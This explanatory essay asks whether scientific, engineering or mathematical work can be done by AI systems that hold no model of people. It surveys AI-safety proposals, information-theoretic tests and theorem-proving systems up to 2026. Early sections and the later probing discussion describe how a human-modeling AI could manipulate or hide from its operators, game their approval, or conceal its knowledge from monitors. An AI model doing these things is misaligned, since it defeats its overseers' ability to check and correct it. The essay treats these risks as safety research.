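# Can any scientific or engineering field be practiced without modeling humans?

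## What does it mean to say that a field needs no model of people?

A human model is a representation, in a person or a machine, that predicts what people believe, want or do. A shopkeeper uses one to guess which apples will sell, and a program uses one to pick the next film for a viewer. Much technical work seems not to need one. The melting point of tin and the number of primes below a million do not depend on anybody's opinion, so it seems that someone or something could find out both while knowing nothing about people. This matters to researchers on the safety of artificial intelligence because some of them have proposed building very capable systems that work only on science, engineering and mathematics and never learn how people think. The objection is that people choose the problems of science, decide what counts as a solution and write the literature, so work in these fields may involve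 knowledge of people.

In early 2019, Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argued for such systems in their essay *Thoughts on Human Models*. Kumar was a research scientist at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and Garrabrant was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. In its *February 2019 Newsletter*, MIRI described the essay as arguing that the field should begin to prioritize approaches that work without human models.

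Most safety researchers at the time, however, wanted AI systems to learn human values, because those values are hard to write down. The systems would learn from what people state, do and approve of, or from the processes in the world that produce those statements and actions. Others wanted systems to imitate human thinking more generally. Kumar and Garrabrant call all of these human models. They distinguish what people want on reflection from the procedures people use to evaluate it, such as approving whatever looks good in the time available. A human model in their sense captures the evaluation procedure, as in their example of an accurate machine-learned predictor of whether people would answer yes or no to a described outcome.

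Kumar and Garrabrant wanted AI systems without human models mainly so that people could check the output independently. Suppose an engineer likes a design that an AI has produced. If the system knows only about the domain, the engineer's approval is fair evidence that the design is good. If the system also knows what engineers like, the design may appeal to the engineer without being good, much as a student who has practiced on past papers may do well in the exam without knowing the subject. In Kumar and Garrabrant's terms, a human model raises the mutual information between the outputs and the human judgment that is supposed to check them. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Knowledge of psychology would also help a faulty system manipulate its operators or hide from them, since it could work out what they would overlook.

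### Four difficulties

Kumar and Garrabrant did not think their arguments decisive, and they listed four difficulties themselves.

The difficulty that Kumar and Garrabrant call usefulness is that nobody quite knows what to do with a system that has no human model. Even if the system had mastered theorem proving or manufacturing with atomic precision, it would still be unclear how to use that ability to create a better future. Giving such power to everyone, or to a few people, does not obviously lead to a world that anyone would want. Somebody has to convert useful tasks into well-specified tasks that make no reference to people, and they require that either people do this alone or systems without human models do it.

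Human models can also be implicit. Tasks that look independent of people still reveal at least a little about the human motives behind them. This is obvious for a mass transit system, which people will ride, but Kumar and Garrabrant think it is true even of abstract puzzles, which carry information about whoever designed them. The puzzles reveal more if the designer has tuned them to stand in for problems of more obvious human concern.

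When people write down an explicit objective for a machine to optimize, they usually leave out something they care about, so researchers moved toward vaguer, higher-level instructions and left the machine to figure out the details. It is hard to see how a machine could turn a vague request into a correct specification (an exact description of what a solution must do) without modeling the person who made the request.

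The last difficulty is that modeling humans may be the best way to perform well at some tasks, for reasons unrelated to understanding the request. If engineers want a machine to reproduce some part of human thinking because that part works well, the machine may also acquire information about human preferences that is hard to remove.

Only the point about performance bears directly on what a problem-solver must know. Usefulness and specification concern handing over the task, which a person might do. The point about implicit models is harder to place. Suppose the setter of a puzzle favors whole-number answers. A learner could pick up that habit as a statistical regularity, with no idea that anybody set the puzzle. Such a regularity is a human trace, a pattern that people's choices have left in data. A trace is much less than a human model, though a capable learner with enough traces might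 build one from them. Kumar and Garrabrant don't estimate how large the leak is in any particular field, and their arguments for and against human modeling rest on plausibility throughout. They do conclude that half-measures are unattractive: human modeling should be done very well to the extent that it is a good idea, and is best avoided entirely to the extent that it is a bad one.

### STEM AI

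The following year, Evan Hubinger, also a research fellow at MIRI, called the proposal STEM AI (for science, technology, engineering and mathematics) in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Under this proposal, developers train a model purely on abstract problems from these subjects. They use transparency tools, which show what a model is computing, to make sure that it is not processing information about anything outside its sandbox. As Kumar and Garrabrant had described, a model without detailed knowledge of human behavior is much less able to trick anyone.

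Hubinger did not think the recipe was safe by itself. In the limit, the best STEM systems would probably still acquire goals that put them at odds with people, and a model that considered only its sandbox could still create other models that considered the world outside it. The larger doubt was whether such a confined system would be useful enough. Hubinger answered that solving many "purely STEM problems", such as protein folding and developing nanotechnology, could bring enormous economic benefits and perhaps cure major illnesses.

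Predicting how a protein folds is close to a fixed problem, because the task and the test of success are both set before work begins. Researchers predict a shape from a sequence of amino acids and compare it with the measured shape. Developing nanotechnology, by contrast, is a program of work in which somebody has to decide what to build, for what purpose and with what margin of safety. Hubinger does not argue that those decisions can be made without modeling people.

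Hubinger also admits that STEM AI, alone among the eleven proposals, could not do alignment work, which means making AI systems pursue what people intend. Its safety comes from not thinking about humans, and alignment research consists largely of thinking about humans and machines together. This could be dangerous, because technology developed with a STEM AI might make advanced AI easier to build without making it more likely to be aligned. Hubinger suggests that the system might focus on applications that could help indirectly, such as whole-brain emulation, but is unsure that this would work. So by Hubinger's own account, at least one branch of engineering does need a model of people.

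*Behaviorist genie*, an undated entry on Arbital, a website that explains AI alignment, describes a related idea. The genie is an AI whose builders keep it from modeling minds in more detail than some approved class of models allows, while it remains extremely good with material objects and technology. It may therefore still use some crude models of people. According to the entry, such a design might need, among other things, a reliable way to tell whenever the AI is trying to model a human, including when it models something that humans have partly affected. This condition is very demanding for science, because people have partly affected nearly every dataset. Paul Christiano, a researcher known for work on training AI from human feedback, commented on Arbital that it would be shocking if anyone accepted so large a loss of effectiveness for safety, and doubted that the restriction made the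 problem much easier anyway.

The genie's builders would draw their line between minds and material objects, and a human body is a material object, so a field can rely heavily on facts about human bodies without modeling people. A model that predicts how a liver enzyme breaks down a drug, or the load at which a thigh bone snaps, doesn't predict what anyone believes, wants or does, and wouldn't help a system guess what an inspector will overlook. The line is less clear for measurements that involve both body and behavior, such as how soon a tired driver brakes or how much pain a patient reports. A field that depends on such measurements needs at least a limited model of people.

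### The stages of research

"Doing chemistry" covers several activities, and knowledge of people might be essential to some and useless for others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* lists four stages that the sociologist Max Weber distinguished in 1917: choosing a problem, gathering evidence, accepting a hypothesis as an adequate answer, and spreading and applying the results. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) divides present-day research with AI into eight stages, from generating ideas to producing posters, slides and videos. Neither list has a separate place for the success criterion, the rule for accepting or rejecting an answer, although much of what worried Kumar and Garrabrant happens there. Adding it and separating solving from checking gives six stages.

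| Stage | What has to happen | Where a human model could come in |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a problem | Someone picks one question out of endlessly many | Guessing what others will find useful or interesting |
| Setting the success criterion | Someone fixes the rule for accepting an answer | Working out what would satisfy the people who want the answer |
| Gathering evidence | Someone measures, experiments or collects records | Allowing for the habits of those who made the records |
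| Solving | Someone or something produces a candidate answer | Borrowing human ways of thinking, or guessing what an examiner expects |
| Checking | Someone or something applies the criterion | Judging whether an expert would find the answer convincing |
| Communicating | Someone tells others | Guessing what the reader already knows |

Researchers can return to earlier stages, as when a reviewer's criticism leads them to run more experiments, an example Kong and colleagues give. The philosopher Philip Kitcher, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that researchers repeat the sequence many times and each time must decide whether the results so far justify continuing or whether to try another approach. Because there are too many truths for science to collect them all, he argues, scientists look for significant ones, and they need value judgments to recognize them.

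Kitcher is arguing about values, which are different from human models. A mathematician who studies primes out of love for them is following a value without predicting anyone. Values become relevant to human modeling when a machine has to choose on people's behalf. Its builders can write down what people care about as a fixed rule, which is fragile in the way Kumar and Garrabrant describe, or they can let the machine learn what people care about, which gives it a human model.

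Checking varies most from field to field. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) ranks the available checks. Formal verifiers such as Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language, are at the top. Software tests and physical experiments rank lower, and human judgment and the opinion of another AI model are near the bottom. Where a field's checks fall in this ranking largely determines whether anyone has to ask a person if an answer is right.

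### Who holds the model

A model of people may be in the solver, or in the colleagues who give it problems and read its answers. People may also have built one into an institution, through a journal's rules, a safety standard or a funder's priorities.

A dispute among philosophers shows how knowledge can move between these places. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that evidence never rules out error, so a scientist who accepts a hypothesis has to weigh how bad it would be to be wrong. For example, some patients die of side effects if a regulator wrongly declares a drug safe, and others die untreated if it wrongly declares the drug unsafe. Philosophers call the risk of such errors inductive risk. Isaac Levi replied in 1960 that scientists take on the standards of their profession when they join it, for instance a rule to reject a hypothesis when the observed significance level is below 5 percent.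 Whoever chose that threshold may have had to think about what people would mind, but a scientist who applies it need not.

Heather Douglas (2000) doubted that all the weighing can be done in advance this way. In experiments on rats exposed to dioxin, experts disagreed about which tissue samples were cancerous, and choosing a cautious classification required considering how underestimating the risk would affect the public. No rule had settled that judgment beforehand. The more such judgments a field leaves to the researcher, the harder it is to keep knowledge of people out of the solver.

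### Three versions of the claim

To say that a field needs no model of people could mean any of these:

- The weak version is that a solver without a human model can solve some fixed problems.
- The middle version is that such a solver can carry a whole field, so long as people do the rest.
- The strong version is that the whole practice of some field needs no human model, whether in the solver, in its colleagues or in its institutions.

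The weak version is true even of a pocket calculator, so the interesting question is how hard a problem a system can solve without a model of people. Ding and colleagues give two examples of systems whose answers a machine can check. AlphaTensor, which DeepMind built to look for faster ways of multiplying matrices, accepts only algebraically valid results, and it learned by playing a mathematical game. FunSearch runs every program it tries through an automatic evaluator, but the programs come from a language model, which learned from enormous amounts of human text. Both systems have a success criterion that doesn't involve people, but only AlphaTensor is good evidence that a solver can do without a model of them.

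Hubinger's STEM AI depends on the middle version, and so does the case Kumar and Garrabrant describe, in which people alone turn useful tasks into well-specified ones. Both therefore depend on how much "the rest" includes. Kong and colleagues, who followed developments up to June 2026, found AI strongest on structured tasks with an external check and weaker where the work called for novelty or scientific judgment. That pattern would fit a division of labor in which people pose the problems and judge the results, and machines do the solving. But it is indirect support at best, because most of the systems they looked at run on language models and use a great deal of knowledge about people when solving problems.

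The strong version of the claim requires only one field that needs no model of people, so a failure in chemistry would not rule out mathematics. But every stage of work in that field must qualify, and communication is a difficult one because anyone who explains a result has to guess what the reader knows. Machines could perhaps exchange checked proofs without explaining anything, but something would still have to select which proofs were worth exchanging. Ding and colleagues find no clean test for novelty or interest. Existing benchmarks use human ratings, language models' judgments, or the degree of overlap with published papers, all of which come directly or indirectly from people.

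## How could one tell whether a task depends on knowledge of people?

A program that predicts melting points well may have learned chemistry, or it may have learned partly which compounds chemists like to measure, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which. Researchers have suggested three tests, each of which can mislead: asking whether the data would change if the people were different, measuring how much the data reveal about people, and removing the human information to see how much worse the program gets.

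### Imagining other builders

The AI safety researcher David Dalrymple, who writes as Davidad, proposed a counterfactual test in *Side-channels* (2022). Developers would train a system only on inputs that would be just as likely in a universe where octopus-like minds of organosilicon (compounds that join carbon to silicon) built the AI and atoms obey the Bohr model. That model, in which electrons circle the nucleus on fixed orbits, works for hydrogen but fails for most heavier atoms. Inputs equally likely in both universes give a learner no evidence about which one it is in, so it can't pick up particular facts about human psychology, viruses or biochemistry.

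A deterministic program gives the same output from the same inputs wherever it runs, so it can learn about the outside world only from those inputs. Developers must therefore also keep out clocks, network connections and sources of randomness. Davidad considered whether memory faults could let information in. Measured fault rates in large computing clusters range from 0.2 to 20 per billion device-hours, and training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 1 to 3 million device-hours. Even at the highest of these figures, the expected number of faults in the whole run is 0.06.

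Davidad's best example of safe input is the games a system plays against itself to learn the board game Go. A simulator of Newtonian physics, filled with randomly shaped objects, would be more useful for engineering and somewhat riskier. Large collections of web text and video do not qualify as safe input.

A table of melting points also fails the test, because tin would melt at a different temperature if atoms obeyed the Bohr model. Crystal structures and protein sequences fail for similar reasons, so the test excludes all of real chemistry as well as knowledge of people. Davidad wanted to exclude chemistry, since a system that knows no virology can't design a virus. But this makes the test far too strict for finding out whether a task depends on knowledge of people. A critic objected that only a few narrow parts of a job like processor design would pass it.

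A looser version of the test would keep the real atoms and change only the builders, from humans to octopuses. The melting point of tin passes this version, because any chemist with a thermometer would find the same value, but the list of compounds whose melting points people have measured does not, because octopuses would have chosen to measure different ones.

Hardly anything passes the test perfectly. People invented the rules of Go and settled on a board of 19 by 19 lines, so self-play passes only if one takes the game as given. Commenters on Davidad's proposal found human traces in computer arithmetic too. Computers store most fractions approximately, and the rounding errors depend on how many digits the designers allowed and even on how many processor cores split up a long sum. Each choice reveals a few bits of information about the designers. Others replied that binary arithmetic is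 so natural that aliens would probably arrive at something similar.

The test is much more informative when a system succeeds. If a system trains only on inputs that pass the test and then solves the task, its solution needed no human model. If the inputs fail, the solution may or may not have needed one, because the system may have ignored any information about people in them.

### Counting the bits

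A quantity would be more useful than a yes or no, because a few bits about rounding errors are less worrying than a library of novels. Garrabrant suggests mutual information. A small invented example shows how to calculate it for abstract puzzles like those Kumar and Garrabrant had in mind.

Suppose that a puzzle setter uses only eight answers and has a favorite, and that each of the eight is equally likely to be the favorite. The setter uses the favorite half the time and otherwise picks evenly among the other seven, so each of those comes up one time in fourteen. A solver who doesn't know the favorite has to treat all eight answers as equally likely, which is log₂ 8 = 3 bits of uncertainty. For a solver who does know it, the uncertainty is

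½ × log₂ 2 + 7 × (1/14) × log₂ 14 ≈ 0.50 + 1.90 = 2.40 bits.

The difference, 3 − 2.40, is about 0.60 bits. This is the mutual information between a single answer and the setter's taste. It measures both how much knowing the favorite helps to predict the answer and how much seeing the answer helps to identify the favorite. If the first answer is 5, the probability that 5 is the favorite rises from one in eight to one in two. If the next answer is also 5, it rises to seven in eight. Each further answer adds less information. Two answers together carry about 1.06 bits, which is less than twice the information in one (1.19 bits), and the total can never exceed 3 bits, because that is enough to identify the favorite with certainty.

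A solver could exploit this by keeping a tally of the answers. Once it had seen enough of them, it could guess the most common one every time and be right about half the time without reading the puzzles. The 0.60 bits reflect the setter's habits, but the solver can use them without modeling a person. If a loaded eight-sided die with the same odds replaced the setter, every number in the calculation would stay the same, including the 0.60. The tally also wouldn't help the solver predict whether the setter would stop favoring that answer after complaints.

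A system trained on traces of human behavior sometimes learns a model of the people who left them. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained networks on 16 million chess games that people had played online. The networks received only the written moves and were trained to predict the next character. Karvonen then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity, to distinguish games by weak players from games by strong ones. It was right 90.5 percent of the time on the larger network and 69.3 percent on a network of the same design with random weights. Training had therefore made the players' skill much easier to read from the network's activity, even though estimating skill was not part of the training objective.

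The network also used what it had learned. When Karvonen added the pattern that marks strong players to the network's activity, its win rate against a weak chess program rose from 16.7 to 43.2 percent in games that began with 20 random moves. Karvonen suggests that the random moves may have looked like bad play, so the network had been predicting the moves of bad players. This is a narrow model of humans, since the network represents something about the players and uses it to predict their moves. The rules of chess do not mention people. The model came from the choice of training data, and a network trained on randomly generated games would have had no players to model.

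Karvonen could check the probe because the database listed every player's rating, but in general nobody has a list of what there is to know about people. The puzzle calculation is also hard to apply more generally, because it assumes eight possible setters with known odds, whereas there is only one humanity. A commenter on Paul Christiano's essay *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* (2021) pointed out that measuring mutual information properly would require repeating the entire training process in many worlds with different humans.

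In a February 2021 conversation with the DeepMind researcher Rohin Shah, published that August, Garrabrant said he did not think mutual information was the right test of whether a system models people. A listener, Donald Hobson, suggested discounting whatever follows from physics and other background facts. This seems necessary, because a system that has learned atomic weights shares information with every chemist without having learned anything about chemists. Garrabrant thought the right concept, which he called "logical mutual information", did not exist yet. He wanted to be able to look inside a system and see whether it was thinking about people, and guessed that this might be possible after 20 years of hard work.

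### The task or the feedback

Shah preferred to treat human modeling as a matter of degree, on a scale from 0 to 10. At first he argued that a system's place on the scale depends mainly on what people want it to do, and much less on where its training feedback comes from. A system that sells insurance has to understand customers no matter how its developers train it. A system that works on physics should stay near the bottom of the scale, even if people supervise its training.

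The training method they had in mind was iterated distillation and amplification, which Christiano proposed. People break a hard problem into easier parts and solve it with the help of AI assistants, and a new system learns to reproduce what the whole team can do. Garrabrant objected that the people in this process do more than solve physics problems. Even if they could solve differential equations in a way that did not depend on being human, they would also have to oversee the system, and their oversight would bring in much more information about people.

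More generally, Shah said, results-based feedback can be fairly independent of people because it depends only on whether the answer is right. Process-based feedback depends on how the system reached the answer, and he knew of no neat, human-independent standard for judging that. A system that learns from people's judgments of its reasoning will therefore learn a good deal about those people. Shah said he had not appreciated this when the conversation began and that his earlier claim had been too strong.

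He gave up only part of it. For physics, he guessed that process-based feedback might multiply the human information in a system by ten, a figure he admitted to making up. For sales or marketing, it might add 1 percent, because the task already contains so much about people. If these guesses are roughly right, the feedback matters most in the fields that seem to need no human model.

Results-based feedback still depends on people to the extent that its success criterion does. A proof checker's verdict depends on the rules of logic, but a city council's verdict on a railway station design depends on the council, and a system that trains on many such verdicts will learn what councils like. The puzzle setter's answer key leaks 0.60 bits per answer even though each answer is either right or wrong.

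Developers could avoid process-based feedback altogether, but Shah and Garrabrant agreed that most supporters of methods like Christiano's would lose interest in a version without it, because judging the reasoning is supposed to make those methods safe. A system trained only on results may reach right answers in ways that nobody understands.

### Taking the human information away

The most direct test is to train one system with information about people and another without it, then compare how well they do the task. Researchers have tried versions of this in theorem proving and chemistry. If the second system does as well as the first, the task can be done without that information.

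Garrabrant wanted to know whether superhuman work in science and engineering was possible without humans. Shah answered that it almost certainly was. He gave the example of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which he thought had already settled the question for some scientific work. But he would bet against training a system to reason well about science in general without learning from people. He thought such a system would need something like evolution to discover how to reason, and that copying people is so much easier that it will probably be the best approach in most cases.

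Garrabrant replied that these are not the only two choices. Researchers can use what they know about making decisions to design the system, so it does not have to evolve everything, and he was not too worried that this would leak human information into it. He also doubted that copying how people actually make decisions is much more useful than copying their ideas about how decisions should be made. Shah disagreed, though not confidently. Shah's view has held up well as a forecast of what developers would do, since most of the research systems in the survey by Kong and colleagues run on language models. It is weaker as a claim about what is possible, because developers who can easily copy people have little reason to find out how far they could get without doing so.

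A recent experiment gives Garrabrant some support. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) replaced human text in an early stage of training with patterns from cellular automata, which are grids of cells in which each cell's next state depends on its neighbors. The grids were 12 by 12, each cell had ten possible states, and a small random neural network supplied a new rule for every sequence. To predict what came next, the model had to work out the rule from the sequence. Octopuses could have generated the same data, so the task seems to pass Davidad's test.

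All the models then trained on ordinary human text. Those that had started on 164 million tokens (small chunks of data) from the automata ended up with about 5 percent lower perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, than those that had started on 1.6 billion tokens of good educational writing. The gain on a set of school mathematics problems was small: with 32 attempts, the models that had started on automata solved 37.9 percent, compared with 36.6 percent for models with no early stage.

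So removing human text from that stage improved the models. But the early stage was short, and the later stage used at least four billion tokens of text, code or mathematics that mostly came from people. The best kind of automaton also depended on the later training data, with simpler patterns suiting code and more complex ones suiting mathematics and web pages. Tuning the patterns to suit human writing therefore puts a little human information back into the training.

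It is also hard to be sure that all the information has been removed. Christiano thought a system's surroundings would inevitably reveal something about people, because the things people make show how they reason and which concepts come naturally to them. He was uneasy about any safety plan that relies on keeping a fixed set of facts from an increasingly capable learner. A system may therefore do well on the removal test because it has worked out the missing facts from what was left.

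Developers could instead try to remove the system's information about people by training it until a second program can no longer extract such facts from its internal activity. The commenter on Christiano's essay saw a difficulty with this too. If the second program already has information about people, its correct answers don't show that the system has any. But if the second program is too weak to learn about people itself, the system may be able to hide its information.

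A drop in performance is just as hard to interpret. Deleting every chemistry paper from a system's training data removes evidence of chemists' habits, but it also removes the chemistry, and the system may do worse only because it lacks the chemistry. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to keep the measurements and remove only what reflects people's choices, for instance by measuring compounds picked at random instead of ones chemists found interesting.

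## Can theorems be proved without knowing anything about people?

Information about people is easier to remove from mathematics than from chemistry, because nobody has to choose what to measure. A system can start from a few axioms (statements accepted without proof), and a program can check whatever the system derives from them. Proving a statement that someone has already written down is therefore the best case for a solver that knows nothing about people.

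### How a program checks a proof

Take the statement 2 + 1 = 3. A formal system can build the whole numbers from 0 by letting s(n) stand for the number after n, so that 1 is s(0), 2 is s(1) and 3 is s(2). Two axioms define addition: n + 0 = n, and n + s(m) = s(n + m). The proof is then

2 + 1 = 2 + s(0) = s(2 + 0) = s(2) = 3.

The first and last steps unfold definitions, the second uses the axiom about s(m), and the third uses the axiom about 0. To check the proof, a program only has to compare each step with the rule meant to justify it.

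Lean does the same thing on a far larger scale. It treats a statement as a type (a description of a kind of object) and a proof as an object of that type. A small program called the kernel checks that the object has that type. Most work in Lean builds on Mathlib, a library in which people have defined the standard objects of mathematics and proved many theorems about them.

The kernel accepts ugly proofs as readily as beautiful ones, whereas a human referee may favor an elegant argument or skip over a gap in a familiar-looking step. In August 2026 Lean verified a proof about fluid equations that a language model had written. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University who worked on the result, called the first version "the most horrendous I have ever read", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). A system trained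 only on whether the kernel accepts its proofs gains nothing by learning what mathematicians like, so Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about designs that merely appeal to the engineer hardly applies.

### Starting from the axioms

*Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) describes Minimo, a system that learns to prove theorems without seeing human proofs or any other human text. It combines a proof environment called Peano, which serves the same purpose as Lean, with a small neural network that starts with random weights. The researchers supply only the axioms for each subject. Minimo invents statements, tries to prove them and learns from the attempts.

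A random network would almost never write a meaningful formula by chance. Minimo therefore writes each conjecture piece by piece. At each step, a program uses the rules of the formal language to work out what can come next, and the network chooses only from those options. After "2 + 1 =", for instance, it can write a number but not another equals sign. Every finished conjecture is therefore well formed, although many are false.

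Minimo looks for a proof with Monte Carlo tree search, which DeepMind's AlphaZero had used to master chess and Go without human examples. The conjecture is the root of the tree and each branch is a legal proof step, such as applying an axiom. The network that writes the conjectures also estimates which steps are promising and which positions are likely to lead to a proof. The search can expand the tree 1,000 times, and it uses most of those expansions on the branches that look best.

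The system also needs conjectures that are hard but still within its reach. When the search finds a proof, Minimo measures its difficulty by how likely the network was to choose those steps. A two-step proof whose steps each had a probability of 0.5 has an overall probability of 0.25, while a five-step proof with steps at 0.2 each has a probability of 0.00032 and counts as much harder. Minimo labels the least likely tenth of the proofs in a batch hard, the most likely half trivial, and the rest easy. The network learns to write statements that fit each label, and Minimo then prompts it to produce hard ones. Because the measure depends on the current network, the standard rises as the network improves, and no person has to rate anything.

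In the first rounds, Minimo proves only 10 to 20 percent of its conjectures, which leaves little to learn from, so the researchers have it relabel its failures. For example, if Minimo tries and fails to prove that 2 + 1 = 0 but derives 2 + 1 = 3 along the way, it treats 2 + 1 = 3 as the original goal, deletes the steps that did not contribute, and trains on the result. A failed search can still yield hundreds of true statements with their proofs. Without relabeling, the system drifted toward trivial conjectures, often 0 = 0 with unnecessary assumptions attached.

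Poesia and colleagues ran Minimo on propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if"), the arithmetic of whole numbers, and group theory, which studies operations that can be combined and undone. Over five rounds of 200 conjectures, the longest proofs grew from 5 to 11 steps in logic, from 4 to 7 in arithmetic and from 4 to 9 in group theory. They also tested it on theorems chosen by people: about 30 from a classic logic textbook by Stephen Kleene, and ten levels of the Natural Number Game, which introduces beginners to Lean. Minimo was not deliberately trained on any of these, but it solved more of them as training went on. Only the final version could prove that (n + 1) + m = (n + m) + 1 for all whole numbers. Its proof uses induction, and the main part takes 12 steps, compared with 7 in a human-written version.

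Minimo comes close to passing the test of the octopus builders. People chose the three subjects, wrote down the axioms and tuned the search, but they gave the network nothing that could teach it what a mathematician believes or wants. Its success therefore shows directly that a solver can prove some theorems people care about without modeling humans.

The theorems Minimo proves are very elementary, though. It never adds them to its library, so every proof starts from the axioms. Mathematicians rely on lemmas, intermediate results that they prove once and reuse, and a proof without them can be exponentially longer. Minimo's conjectures became harder mainly by becoming longer. The group theory conjecture that needed the longest proof does little more than multiply the identity element by itself several times, which leaves it unchanged. Poesia and colleagues leave to future work both growing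 a library and determining which conjectures are interesting.

### Problems from people, proofs from machines

DeepMind's AlphaGeometry (2024) falls between Minimo and a language model trained on the whole literature. It learned from synthetic theorems. Its makers generated random diagrams of points, lines and circles, and a hand-built solver deduced everything it could about each one. They then traced each conclusion back to the facts it depended on, which gave them a theorem and its proof. After training on at least 100 million of these, the system solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, about as many as an average gold medalist. AlphaGeometry is better evidence than Minimo that a system can get far without human proofs, but only for one narrow subject, and people had built much of their knowledge of that subject into the solver's rules.

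Two other systems that Poesia and colleagues mention, TacticZero and rlCoP, learned to prove theorems by trial and error, without human proofs. But they still trained on problems that people had written. Such problems can reflect the people who wrote them even when nobody supplies the solutions, just as the puzzles reflected their setter's favorite answers.

AlphaProof, another DeepMind system from 2024, relied much more on human work. DeepMind started with a language model trained on code and mathematical text, then trained it on human-written Lean proofs before it began to practice. To create practice problems, DeepMind used another model to translate about a million problems that people had written in ordinary language into tens of millions of formal statements. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each one, and Lean checked the attempts. A wrong translation was still useful, because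 it was a well-defined statement that might be provable. So AlphaProof found most of its practice proofs itself, but people had largely determined which mathematics it practiced. At the 2024 Olympiad, people translated the six problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof solved three of them.

### The proofs of 2026

The strongest provers are now language models. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI released a proof that a fluid obeying the Navier–Stokes equations can reach infinite speed in a finite time, even if it starts at rest and the force on it is smooth. This settled one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and another model translated it into Lean in another 17 hours. In October OpenAI's AI proved the Unique Games Conjecture, a central conjecture about which optimization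 problems are hard to solve even approximately.

On November 20, Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a heavily AI-assisted proof that a Navier–Stokes fluid can blow up with no outside force. The same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with an internal version of Anthropic's Claude. The hypothesis is that the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are spread out, equals zero only at the negative even integers and at points with real part ½. The Lean proof is 17 million lines long.

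All these systems had access to a great deal of human writing. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the agents could read a stored copy of the internet, though it does not describe the text its model was trained on. Humans had also largely worked out the route to the proof. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, had shown how to stack infinitely many well-behaved flows so that the combination blows up, but the force they needed was rough. The remaining step was to make the force smooth, and Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI's agents relied heavily on the pair's work.

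The other proofs also used existing ideas. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) wrote that the November fluid proof followed one of the expected paths, in which a computer finds an approximate solution and rigorous estimates turn it into an exact one. From a very early look at the Riemann proof, Tao thought it used the full power of the Langlands program, which connects number theory to other parts of mathematics.

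Alpöge wrote in his announcement, quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, that the argument descends from one by Sergei Stepanov, who proved a similar statement in a simpler setting in 1969. Stepanov's method uses something like calculus, which has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. Alpöge steered the work toward a substitute, a long chain of transformations called theta lifts, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

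An earlier result shows more clearly how such a system works with the literature. In August 2026 Anthropic published a paper by Claude (2026) about the zeros of the zeta function. A person posed the problem and guided the investigation, and Claude produced and verified the argument. During the work, Claude downloaded 54 research papers and proposed 650 ideas that all failed.

Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, found many familiar ideas in OpenAI's October proof of a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis. He said in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that people had toyed with these ideas but had perhaps lacked the courage or foresight to put them together. But the Riemann proof looked completely different to him at first glance.

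Knowing what other people were working on may also have mattered. Buckmaster has suggested that OpenAI's researchers or agents benefited from work that he and Alpöge had done with OpenAI's models. OpenAI denies that anyone there saw the pair's work before its release, but it could not rule out that anonymized data from their use of its products had helped improve its models.

OpenAI says its effort began after a rumor that two Millennium problems had been solved. The rumor was inaccurate, since Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved related problems and not Navier–Stokes itself. It was still useful, because if someone has solved a problem with today's tools, it is worth spending millions of dollars of computing on similar ones. This knowledge about people helped other people decide what to attempt, but an agent that has already been given the problem doesn't need it.

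### Did the proofs depend on human text?

The 2026 cases don't show that difficult mathematics requires human text, because no system in them had to do without it. Minimo's results don't show that human text is unnecessary either, because a method that finds proofs of 11 steps may never find one of 17 million lines. Better evidence would come from a removal test on hard problems, in which only one of two otherwise identical provers learns from human proofs.

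A different approach to the fluid equations shows the appeal and limits of working without the literature. In September 2026 a team that included Anima Anandkumar of Caltech used a physics-informed neural network, which needs no text and learns a solution by reducing the amount by which its output violates the equations. In The Straits Times' *What AI means for the fate of mathematics* (2026), Anandkumar said that OpenAI was in some sense "more reliant on humans" than the team was. The newspaper described the network as having solved the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. Tao was more cautious in a post (2026), writing that the network had found a promising candidate for a flow that blows up, but that a rigorous proof that the candidate is stable was still lacking. People had also designed the network, and the team used other AI tools to search the literature and write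 part of the argument in Lean.

Even if a prover needed human text, it might not need a model of humans. A mathematics paper contains theorems, whose truth doesn't depend on people. It also contains clues about which methods tend to work, and information about its authors, such as what they find obvious and whom they want to impress. A prover could need only the theorems and the methods. The finished Riemann proof seems to be an example. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), its code depends directly only on Mathlib, and no step in it can appeal to what anyone believes or wants.

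To find the proof, however, Claude had to understand what Alpöge was asking for, and it may have chosen its steps partly by predicting what a good mathematician would try. Nobody can tell from the finished proof whether it did.

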